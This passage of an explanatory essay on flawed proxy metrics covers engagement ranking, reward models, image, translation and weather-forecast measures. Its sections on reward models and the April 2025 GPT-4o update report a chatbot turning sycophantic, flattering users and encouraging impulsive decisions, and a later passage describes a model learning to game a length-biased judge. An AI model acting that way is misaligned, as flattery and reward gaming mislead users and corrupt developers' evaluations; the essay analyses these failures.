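Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with users' judgements. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows the average difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

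| Rating | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the chronological ones overall, but preferred the chronological ones for political tweets. The study therefore does not support the claim that engagement ranking generally shows people what they don't want. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and it covered only a short period.

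Milli and colleagues also sorted the same twenty or so tweets by how much each user had said she wanted to see them. The ten highest-rated tweets were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore leave people with a more one-sided view of politics.

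### The case for engagement

Platforms can reply that people engage with what they value, and that they use a service less without engagement ranking. In 2020 experiments, switching users to a mostly chronological feed reduced the time they spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%, on average over three months. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. These figures measure engagement, which engagement ranking should raise. But several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that retention was also substantially lower among users without engagement ranking, and stayed lower for months or years.

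A chronological feed is not necessarily healthier. In the 2020 experiments, it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. These experiments do not isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because switching to a chronological feed also removed the ordinary ranking's many quality filters.

The retention data support using a mixture of signals rather than either extreme. Workshop participants generally believed that giving weight to quality raises long-term retention, even though higher-quality content often has lower predicted engagement. Several platforms reported that predicted answers to surveys about individual posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?", correlated with retention. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. But few users answer them, so a model has to predict the rest, and one platform reported a typical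 correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

Retention is still a proxy for benefit, since people may return to a service out of habit or because their friends use it. Measuring well-being directly takes large surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the same formula as before, detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations takes 16/0.01² = 160,000 people per version, all of whom must complete a questionnaire. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the lack of a measurable effect does not prove that platforms do no harm.

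### How approval becomes a reward

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its standing instructions. Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job and start a business. She can rate the reply at once, but she may not know for a year whether it was good advice, and the developer may never find out.

Developers commonly turn human approval into a training signal by showing people two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is modelled as

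P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A similar model can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. If people tend to approve of agreement, the chatbot learns to agree, and pushing the score too far leads to over-optimisation.

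OpenAI combines several reward signals, and their relative weights affect the result much as they do in a news feed. The following numbers are invented:

| Reply | Main signal | Predicted user rating | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

With the first pair of weights, training favours the candid reply. If 0.2 of the weight is moved to user ratings, training favours the flattering reply instead, although neither signal has changed.

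### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

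OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

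Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people use the model. The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because user ratings were now part of the training. A model trained to earn more approval should do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved.

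Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. Managers had to choose between favourable figures and a few people's impressions, and they released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

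The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a release. It said it would stop a release based on testers' judgements even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction in its training data.

The testers' doubts show that people who read the replies can notice some faults in a slow-to-measure goal early, even if nobody has measured them. Long-term satisfaction may be less help. It would expose flattery that users tire of or come to regret, but not bad advice that they still enjoy and rate highly.

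## Why replacement measures fall short

An engineer who knows that a proxy is flawed can look for a better one, but a replacement has to meet several requirements. It has to match people's judgements, even when two competitors are close. If developers train systems on it, a higher score must still mean a better result after an optimiser has raised the score as far as it can. It should also take little compute and give every laboratory the same number, and enough researchers have to adopt it for their results to be comparable. Several newer measures match people's judgements better than PSNR and BLEU do, but each of the main candidates fails at least one of the other requirements.

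### How the newer image measures work

SSIM, the best-known alternative to squared error, compares small patches from the same place in two pictures. Wang and Bovik give its formula as

S = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) × (σ₁₂ + C₃)/(σ₁σ₂ + C₃).

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ is its standard deviation, and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants C prevent division by numbers close to zero. The first factor compares brightness, the second contrast, and the third structure, meaning whether light and dark pixels fall in the same places. Each factor is 1 for a perfect match. A program moves the patch across the picture one pixel at a time and averages the results. MS-SSIM does the same at several scales.

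All three changes in this table have an MSE of 400. The constants are zero.

| Change | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 20 grey levels to every pixel (average brightness 100) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Adding random noise to clear sky (σ = 5) | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Adding the same noise to gravel (σ = 60) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

SSIM gives its lowest score to the noise in the sky, where a viewer would notice it most. In the test with a photograph of Einstein, the brighter version and the heavily compressed one had the same MSE, and SSIM rightly scored the brighter one higher, at 0.987 against 0.580. But SSIM does less well when a picture is shifted slightly. It gave one of the shifted versions only 0.404, although that picture looks almost as good as the original. A later variant, CW-SSIM, tolerates small shifts and scored the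 same picture 0.933.

VMAF, which Netflix released in 2016, combines several simpler measures of video quality. One is visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's information a viewer could still extract from the distorted version. Another measures lost detail, and a third measures how much the picture changes between frames. A regression model trained on viewers' ratings turns these numbers into a score from 0 to 100.

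LPIPS relies on a neural network that researchers first trained to name objects in photographs. Each layer of the network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. The formula in *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) is a weighted sum of squared errors,

LPIPS = Σ wⱼ × MSE(map j of picture 1, map j of picture 2),

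after each map has been normalised. LPIPS therefore still uses squared error, but between patterns instead of pixels. The weights w come from a large collection of human judgements of similarity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, reports that network features predicted these judgements far better than PSNR or SSIM did, even when the network had learned without labels. The same team had collected the judgements, so this was not an independent test.

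### What happens when a network trains on them

Agreement with human ratings of existing pictures does not show that a measure is safe to optimise. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) first tested 17 measures by having a program alter a damaged copy of a photograph to improve its score against the original. With MSE, this process leads straight back to the original. The score improved substantially with all 17 measures, but in many cases the final picture looked worse than the damaged copy.

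Replacement measures can fall short because many of them discard information. If a measure compares only the differences between neighbouring pixels, a copy of an image that is 50 grey levels too dark everywhere gets a perfect score, and an optimiser gets no signal to correct it. The missing information may not matter in a test on ordinary distortions, because few of them affect only what the measure ignores, but an optimiser can produce any error that the measure does not penalise.

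Ding and colleagues kept 11 measures and used each to train networks to denoise, deblur, enlarge or compress pictures. They first trained every network on mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel errors, so the experiment tested whether further training on a newer measure helped. Twenty-five people then compared the results in pairs, with at least five judging each of the 4,400 pairs.

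MAE and MS-SSIM gave the best results for removing noise. LPIPS and DISTS, a similar network-based measure, gave the best results for the other three tasks. MS-SSIM was not significantly better than MAE on any of the four tasks, although it predicts ratings in the standard collections far better. Many of the other measures did worse than MAE.

The failures differed by measure. Networks trained on FSIM, VSI or GMSD, which depend heavily on edge strength, produced false ripples beside edges. Those trained on VIF exaggerated contrast. Those trained on MAE or MS-SSIM tended to blur images, much as those trained on MSE do. Networks trained on LPIPS or DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas, apparently because these measures score it as plausible texture.

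The experiment used only 20 test pictures, and the participants were 18 to 22 years old with some knowledge of image processing. Ding had also helped devise DISTS. Even so, the results are good evidence that network-based measures can improve on pixel errors as training losses for some tasks. They also show that how well a measure predicts ratings is a poor guide to whether it will work as a loss.

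### Raising VMAF without improving compression

A developer can raise some scores without training anything. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova et al. (2019) found colour and contrast adjustments that raised the VMAF of compressed videos while hardly lowering SSIM, and warned that developers could use them to cheat in codec comparisons. Suppose a codec reaches a VMAF of 90 at 4 Mbit/s and 93 at 5 Mbit/s. If a contrast filter adds three points at 4 Mbit/s without using more bits, the codec appears to need 20% less bitrate to reach 93.

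The VIF component probably explains part of this. As Wang and Bovik describe it, VIF treats each detail in the distorted picture as the original detail multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. For a single detail, the score is

log(1 + g²s/(1 + v)) / log(1 + s),

where s is the strength of the original detail and v is the strength of the added noise, both relative to the noise in the viewer's own visual system. Take s = 15. An exact copy scores 1, and a compressed copy with v = 1 scores 0.77. Stretching the compressed copy's contrast by 20% multiplies the detail by 1.2 and v by 1.44. The score rises to 0.83, although the stretch has restored nothing that compression removed. If the developer stretches an exact copy instead, it scores 1.12, higher than the original.

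Some viewers do like extra contrast, so VMAF's higher score for it is not simply a mistake. But any codec's developer can add the same filter, so the gain is irrelevant to which codec compresses better. Standards groups switch off video filtering in their tests for a similar reason. In 2020, Netflix responded with VMAF NEG, short for "no enhancement gain", which limits the gain so that added contrast no longer raises the score. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) reported that some kinds of preprocessing could exploit the new version too. Fixing one weakness makes cheating harder but does not rule out others. AV2's test conditions offer some protection by requiring several metrics, since a trick that raises one may lower another.

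### Thirty-six measures and 9,618 pictures

The measures also disagree more as the differences between pictures get smaller. In *JPEG AIC2026*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) compressed 70 source pictures with conventional and neural codecs and applied 36 quality measures to the 9,618 results. For each combination of picture and codec, they chose about 20 versions spaced roughly 0.2 just-noticeable differences apart, where one just-noticeable difference is the distortion that half of observers would notice. In TID2013, an older collection often used to validate measures, neighbouring levels are about 2 just-noticeable differences apart.

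Jenadeleh and colleagues found that, for every source picture, the average disagreement between measures grew as the steps in quality became finer. They scored each pair's disagreement as 1 minus the average of its Spearman and Kendall rank correlations, ignoring their signs, then averaged the scores over all pairs. A pair with correlations of 0.90 and 0.75, for instance, scores 0.175.

This can affect comparisons of codecs. For one source picture, the versions compared included some from Cool-Chic, a neural codec set to minimise Wasserstein distortion, a measure that tolerates small movements and changes of texture. LPIPS and two other network-based measures gave these versions some of their best scores, but several conventional measures scored them lower. Wasserstein distortion was itself one of the measures that favoured them. Its favourable score is weak evidence of quality because the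 codec was set to minimise it.

Some increase in disagreement is unavoidable, because two measures that track quality with small independent errors will agree about large differences but often disagree about tiny ones. A metric's correlation falls for the same reason when only good systems remain. Disagreement in this collection is probably also higher than usual, because its developers deliberately chose many source pictures that cause measures to disagree. The practical difficulty remains, since codec developers often have to choose between versions that differ very little.

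When two measures rank a pair of pictures in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong unless the pictures are equally good, but the disagreement does not show which one. A majority vote would not settle the question either, because SSIM and three of its relatives gave highly correlated rankings, so together they count for little more than one vote. The collection has no human ratings yet. Jenadeleh and colleagues intend it for future viewing studies, and they chose the steps of 0.2 using another automatic measure, ColorVideoVDP.

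This variety also makes it harder for a field to stop using PSNR. Authors can coordinate on a replacement only if they know which one the others will choose. When dozens of candidates give conflicting results on the cases that matter, PSNR remains the easiest measure to agree on, even for people who consider it a poor guide to quality.

### When accuracy and realism conflict

Even a perfect model of human vision would not be enough to judge a restored picture, because being close to the original and looking real are different goals. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that these goals conflict when the damaged picture could have come from more than one original, as when a program enlarges a small photograph.

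They defined distortion as the average dissimilarity between the original and the restored picture, by whatever measure the engineer chooses. Realism depends on how closely the restored pictures, as a group, match the statistics of natural photographs. Suppose a judge sees either a restored picture or a real photograph, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The best possible judge is right with probability

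½ + d/2,

where d is a distance between the two groups, from 0 to 1. At perfect realism, d is zero and the judge can only guess.

Blau and Michaeli proved that lowering the limit on average distortion can never improve the best realism that any algorithm could achieve. This is almost true by definition, because a stricter limit leaves fewer algorithms to choose from. They also proved that, under a mild condition on how realism is measured, a given reduction in the limit sacrifices the most realism near the lowest possible distortion. These results matter because minimising distortion does not generally produce realistic pictures. For example, if a pixel must be either dark or light, the answer that minimises MSE is a grey that cannot occur. They further proved that if a measure has a single best algorithm, and that algorithm's pictures match natural ones, small changes in the task will break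 the match. If several algorithms tie for best, at least one of them produces unrealistic pictures. The proofs cover SSIM and distances between network features as well as MSE.

They also found that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum MSE, which lowers PSNR by at most about 3 dB. This is because an algorithm that picks one possible original at random, according to its probability, as in the example of the hair, produces perfectly realistic results with exactly twice the minimum MSE.

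It often takes less work. In the earlier Wiener filter example, a gain of 0.8 minimised the error but made the signal too flat, and a gain of 0.894 restores the right variance. The second row gives the same calculation for the fine texture.

| | Lowest possible error | Error with the right variance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with variance 100 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 6% |
| Texture with variance 5 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 42% |

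However, only a sixth of the realistic texture's variance comes from the original texture, and the rest is noise with the right strength.

A compromise is cheaper still. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives an exact formula that Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021 for MSE and a standard measure of distance between distributions:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)².

D* is the lowest possible MSE, P* is the distance between the pictures with that MSE and natural ones, and P is the distance the engineer will accept, up to P*. Removing half of P* adds only a quarter as much error as removing all of it. In the texture example, removing half would raise the error from 4.2 to 4.6.

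Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs, using six measures of distortion and an automatic measure of realism. None combined very low distortion with very high realism. Weak algorithms could improve on both, but among the leading ones, less distortion went with less realism. This is another reason a measure that works for poor systems can mislead once they are good. Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting both a distortion measure and a realism measure. They also found that the tradeoff tended to be milder for distortion measures that capture what a picture shows instead of its exact pixels, so better measures can reduce the problem but not remove it.

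MSE is hard to replace partly because users have different goals. Someone enlarging an old family photograph may be happy with invented detail such as skin texture, but a doctor reading a scan may not be. A third user may want a program to recognise objects in the restored picture. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that an algorithm cannot in general minimise recognition errors, distortion and lack of realism at once. No single number can be the right objective for all three users, so a committee writing one standard for everyone has to decide whose needs count most.

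### COMET's software and its odd scores

Translation has a stronger candidate for a replacement. COMET starts from a language model trained on many languages, and developers then train it further to predict human ratings from the source text, the translation and a reference. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, showed how much its scores can depend on the software. They scored the same system's translations with the same COMET model under two versions of the package:

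| Translation from English into | Version 1.1.2 | Version 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |

One score rises and the other falls, so readers can't correct for the version by adding a constant. Researchers may not notice the problem, because anyone with an old version of Python got the older package automatically.

Numerical precision can matter too. Storing COMET's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 saved time on a graphics processor and made no meaningful difference to the results. When Zouhar and colleagues modified the software to use 8 bits, the average score for English-to-German translations rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of pairs of translation systems that COMET ranked in the same order as human raters fell from 88.5% to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.

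COMET also gives surprising scores to inputs unlike those in its training data. Empty Chinese translations received an average score of 0.392, compared with 0.862 for a real system's output. If a system returned nothing for 1% of sentences, its average would fall by only 0.0047, a little over half of what it would lose if empty lines scored zero. For 6 of the 2,075 English sentences, the empty line scored higher than the real translation. Output in the wrong language can also score well. In a test of translation into Ukrainian, Russian output scored 0.807, while the correct Ukrainian scored 0.832.

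Another problem is that COMET's scores depend on the ratings used to train it. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest quarter of the English-to-German ratings and retrained it, its average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A score of 0.80 may therefore indicate different levels of quality in two languages.

Most of these faults have simple remedies. Zouhar and colleagues released a program, sacreCOMET, that records the version and settings used to compute a score. They advise researchers to give empty or wrong-language translations a score of zero. They also advise running BLEU or chrF alongside COMET to catch malformed output, which gives researchers one reason to keep computing BLEU after adopting its replacement.

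Despite these faults, COMET is a better metric than BLEU for choosing between two working translation systems. It clearly beat BLEU in Microsoft's large comparison with human ratings. Empty lines that outscore a translation are rare and easy to filter, and BLEU scores have long varied with settings too. The case for COMET is less clear when developers optimise for it, for instance by generating many translations and keeping the one with the highest COMET score. They are then searching for unusual outputs that score well, and COMET's training offers the least assurance that its scores are accurate for such outputs.

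### Language models as judges

A researcher can describe what counts as a good summary or answer and ask a language model to rate text against that description, even if nobody has trained a metric for that kind of text. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric*, these ratings often match human judgments better than older metrics do, but the correlations are still low to moderate and vary a lot between methods.

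According to the review, judging models may rate answers higher for being long, polished but inaccurate, or familiar to the model. They can also inherit social biases. Their ratings change with the wording of the instructions, even when the quality being assessed stays the same. Asking the model to explain its ratings brings them closer to people's ratings, so two researchers using the same model may get different results if only one asks for explanations.

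When two competitors are close, a small bias can change which one ranks higher. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's quality plus half a point for every 100 words. A 100-word answer with a quality of 8.0 scores 8.5, while a 300-word answer with a quality of 7.5 scores 9.0. If a developer uses this judge as a reward, the model can learn to write longer answers without writing better ones. A correction for length, such as the one in the benchmark AlpacaEval-LC, helps against this bias but not against biases nobody has identified.

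Judges based on large language models are also slower and more expensive than word-matching metrics. If a company changes or withdraws the model, researchers may be unable to reproduce earlier scores. Many users do not know how reliable their judge is for their own task, since most papers in Yang and colleagues' survey that used such a judge did not report checking it against human judgments.

### The cost and limits of asking people

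Human evaluation is the usual standard for all these measures, but it is a poor everyday replacement because the number of judgements it needs grows quickly as competitors get closer in quality. At the same error rates as in the A/B tests, it needs roughly 1.96/δ² independent comparisons, where δ is how far the preference is from an even split.

| Share of viewers who prefer the better version | Comparisons needed |
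|---|---|
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

In AIC2026, each of the 70 source pictures has up to 140 compressed versions. Comparing every two versions of the same picture would involve about 680,000 pairs. With five viewers per pair and ten seconds per judgement, this would take around 9,500 hours. Researchers can save most of this effort by choosing informative pairs, but one earlier study that Jenadeleh and colleagues describe still collected 54,000 comparisons for only 1,200 pictures.

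Researchers can also make small differences easier to see. The JPEG committee's recent method for viewing tests enlarges the pictures, amplifies the errors and switches rapidly between versions. But people do not normally look at pictures this way, so a difference that is obvious when the picture flickers may not matter to someone scrolling through photographs.

People's ratings also depend on how they are collected. Starting in 2017, the yearly translation evaluations asked raters to score translations from 0 to 100. They later switched to other methods, including one in which raters mark individual errors. The older scores are still the largest source of training data for metrics like COMET. On a scale from 0 to 1, their averages range from 0.51 for German-to-Czech to 0.91 for Hindi-to-Bengali. Zouhar and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to differences in the quality of the systems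 that people happened to rate. A metric trained on these scores can learn a bias toward high scores for one language and low scores for another, even if every rater did the job well.

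## Cases in which the proxy was replaced

Some fields have replaced a flawed proxy despite these obstacles. Developers of machine-learned weather forecasts moved from squared error to better training losses between 2023 and 2025. Netflix replaced PSNR with VMAF for deciding how to compress its films, and the organisers of the main translation competition rank systems by human judgement instead of BLEU. In all three cases, people still use the old measure for some purposes.

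### Why squared error smoothed the weather

Traditional weather forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. Neural networks trained on decades of past weather have recently matched or beaten these programs on many measures. The first successful networks, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, learned by minimising squared error. Researchers also used squared error to compare models. According to *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), root-mean-square error (RMSE) was the key measure in WeatherBench, a 2020 benchmark.

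A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which for weather is a smooth map. Meteorologists describe the incentive as a double penalty. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of ten districts, but nobody can tell which:

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| 20 mm in the wrong district | 800 |
| No rain anywhere | 400 |
| 2 mm in every district | 360 |

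A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong district incurs two penalties, one for missing the storm where it occurs and one for predicting it where it doesn't. A forecaster who picks a district at random is right one time in ten, which lowers the average penalty only to 720. A forecast of drizzle everywhere therefore gets the best score, even though that weather cannot happen.

The smoothing gets worse in longer forecasts because uncertainty grows. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) reports that the output of a version of GraphCast trained only on six-hour forecasts stayed fairly sharp, but became progressively smoother with training on two-day and then three-day forecasts.

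Values calculated from an average can also be misleading. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, as it would be on a calm day. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that GraphCast substantially underestimated wind speeds for this reason.

Smooth forecasts are also a poor basis for estimating probabilities. Weather agencies estimate these by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 15 of 50 forecasts contain a storm, the estimated chance of a storm is 30%. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that smoothing makes the members of an ensemble too similar, so its probabilities become unreliable. When Price and colleagues built an ensemble from GraphCast, it beat the leading physics-based ensemble,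 run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on only 27% of their targets.

Price and colleagues' own model, GenCast, is a diffusion model that generates one possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process from that state. Its forecasts remain sharp even at 15 days. In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast was significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

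### A score for a range of outcomes

That comparison used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists already used to evaluate ensembles. For an outcome y,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, and a lower total is better. Suppose the outcome will be 0 or 100 with equal chance:

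| Forecast | Average distance from the outcome | Credit for spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 or 100, with equal chance | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 with 80% chance, 100 with 20% | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| −50 or 150, with equal chance | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The forecast with the true probabilities scores best, because CRPS, like cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule. Exaggerating the spread, as in the last row, increases the distance more than the credit. The squared error of the average forecast is the same for the first, second and last rows, because all three average 50.

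CRPS also works as a training loss, because small changes in the forecast values change it smoothly almost everywhere. A developer needs only two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each training example. The "fair" version of the score, which corrects for the small size of the ensemble, is then

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

This version fails when x₁ equals y exactly. The score is then zero whatever the value of x₂, so training doesn't correct even an absurd second forecast. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) solved this by mixing 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one, which gives less credit for spread when the ensemble is small. When x₁ equals y, the mixed score rises by 0.0125 points for every unit of distance between x₂ and y, which is tiny but enough for the training algorithm to determine which way to move x₂.

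### How ECMWF switched

ECMWF's researchers had also built a diffusion model, but they chose CRPS for the ensemble version of their Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Lang and Magnusson give practical reasons. A diffusion model runs its network many times for each forecast step, while a model trained on CRPS runs it once. Developers can also train the CRPS model over many consecutive steps, and it was more accurate in ECMWF's tests. Training took about a week on 128 graphics processors, but one processor can then produce a 15-day forecast in about four minutes.

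ECMWF put AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time and was trained to minimise squared error, into operation on 25 February 2025. The ensemble, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July. In tests on forecasts from February to September 2024, its research version had improved on the physics-based ensemble by 5–20% for most variables above the surface. Lang and Magnusson later reported gains of up to 25%, but that maximum describes only the most favourable variable. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* gives a more useful figure, a typical error reduction of 5–15% for forecasts some days ahead.

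Haiden and Chevallier report that both AIFS models predict the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based system but make the storms too weak. At least for the ensemble, the cause may be the coarser grid rather than the training loss, because AIFS uses a grid of about 30 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based system.

Google DeepMind then also moved from diffusion to CRPS. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) report that their new model, FGN, had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. It produced a forecast eight times faster, despite taking twice as many steps.

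A model trained on CRPS should do well on CRPS, so results on other measures are more informative. FGN predicted the paths of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead, though its shorter time steps explain part of this gain. FGN is also much larger than GenCast, but Alet and colleagues found that a smaller, simpler version still beat GenCast on nearly everything.

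Other developers have adopted the same approach. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) lists NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and a model called Huracan among those trained on CRPS. Google's latest system, which Rasp, Babenko and colleagues describe in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), also minimises CRPS. It is now in operation and produces a new 64-member ensemble every hour.

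### What CRPS misses

Developers usually calculate CRPS separately for each place and variable, then average the scores. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a storm will hit two neighbouring towns, and otherwise it will hit neither. A forecast that treats the towns as independent gives each one the correct 50%, so it gets the best possible CRPS. But it puts the chance of the storm hitting both towns at 25% instead of 50%, which matters to an emergency service that covers both.

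FGN mostly avoids this error because all the random variation in each step of a forecast comes from just 32 numbers that affect the whole globe, so neighbouring places tend to vary together. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that this design doesn't guarantee FGN will avoid the error, and some of their humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns.

ECMWF researchers Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) found a related fault in the ordinary CRPS. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, they scored artificial forecasts made of waves and got the same CRPS whether or not the waves had the right length. Their alternative loss smooths the forecast and the observed weather, then applies CRPS separately to the smoothed maps and to the fine detail that smoothing removed. When they trained one version of the ECMWF model with each loss, the two had almost identical scores,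 but the version trained on the ordinary loss produced wobblier pressure contours, with more fine variation than the real atmosphere has.

*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) also found too much fine detail after training on CRPS alone, whereas *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained this way tend to have too little. Both results are plausible if CRPS does little to control fine detail, because the amount then depends largely on the model's design.

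ECMWF adopted the multi-scale loss on 12 May 2026, less than a year after AIFS ENS went into operation. This second switch was easier than most changes of metric because it happened within ECMWF's own training software, so forecast users did not have to adopt a new measure.

### Where forecasters still use squared error

ECMWF still runs AIFS Single, which it upgraded on the same day as the ensemble. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the model's forecasts became somewhat less smooth and physically more realistic, but that this did not directly improve its verification scores. The paper uses RMSE to compare the model's wave forecasts with those of the physics-based system, and ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* uses it to compare the old and new versions' temperature forecasts.

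Researchers also use RMSE in the main comparisons of ensembles, calculating it for the average of the members. ECMWF's scorecards show it beside CRPS. Price and colleagues reported that GenCast equalled or beat ECMWF's ensemble on RMSE for 96% of targets, and Alet and colleagues reported that FGN beat GenCast on RMSE for all of their targets. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), which introduces a newer model, reports both RMSE and CRPS.

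Keeping RMSE did little to discourage weather researchers from switching to sharper models, because they could average an ensemble's forecasts and still report a competitive RMSE. In the example with outcomes of 0 and 100, the members of a good ensemble average 50, so their average has the same mean squared error as the blurred forecast, while a single member would have twice as much. An image restoration program, however, usually delivers one picture, so making it more realistic tends to lower its PSNR.

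ECMWF could change its own forecasts without waiting for the rest of the field to agree, although a committee representing its member states reviews their accuracy every year. In October 2025 the committee called the first improvements from AIFS ENS "particularly encouraging". ECMWF also kept its physics-based system, which supplies the starting conditions for AIFS, so it still bears the cost of running that system.

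### Netflix's encoding decisions

In 2015 Netflix began choosing compression settings separately for each film or series, because a simple cartoon needs fewer bits than an action film. It measured quality with PSNR at first, then in 2016 introduced VMAF, a quality metric it had developed with university researchers. By 2018 it was compressing each shot at several resolutions and settings, scoring the results with VMAF, and choosing the versions that gave the best quality for the bits available.

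Netflix used VMAF to help choose among finished versions of each shot, so the encoder could keep using squared error for its decisions about individual blocks. Trying five resolutions and ten settings requires 50 VMAF scores per shot, rather than one for every option in every block. The metric also does not need a usable gradient for this purpose.

Netflix could make the change alone because it compresses its own catalogue. Its files still followed existing video standards, so viewers' devices could play them without modification. The company had to pay for viewing tests, research and many extra rounds of compression, but a streaming service can recover such costs because it compresses a film once and sends it to many people.

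VMAF's tendency to reward added contrast also matters less inside Netflix than in a public contest. Netflix has no reason to inflate its own scores, and it is unlikely to do so by accident when choosing among resolutions and compression settings. Outside the company, PSNR remained the main measure for developing video standards, where Netflix is only one of many participants.

### Human ranking at WMT

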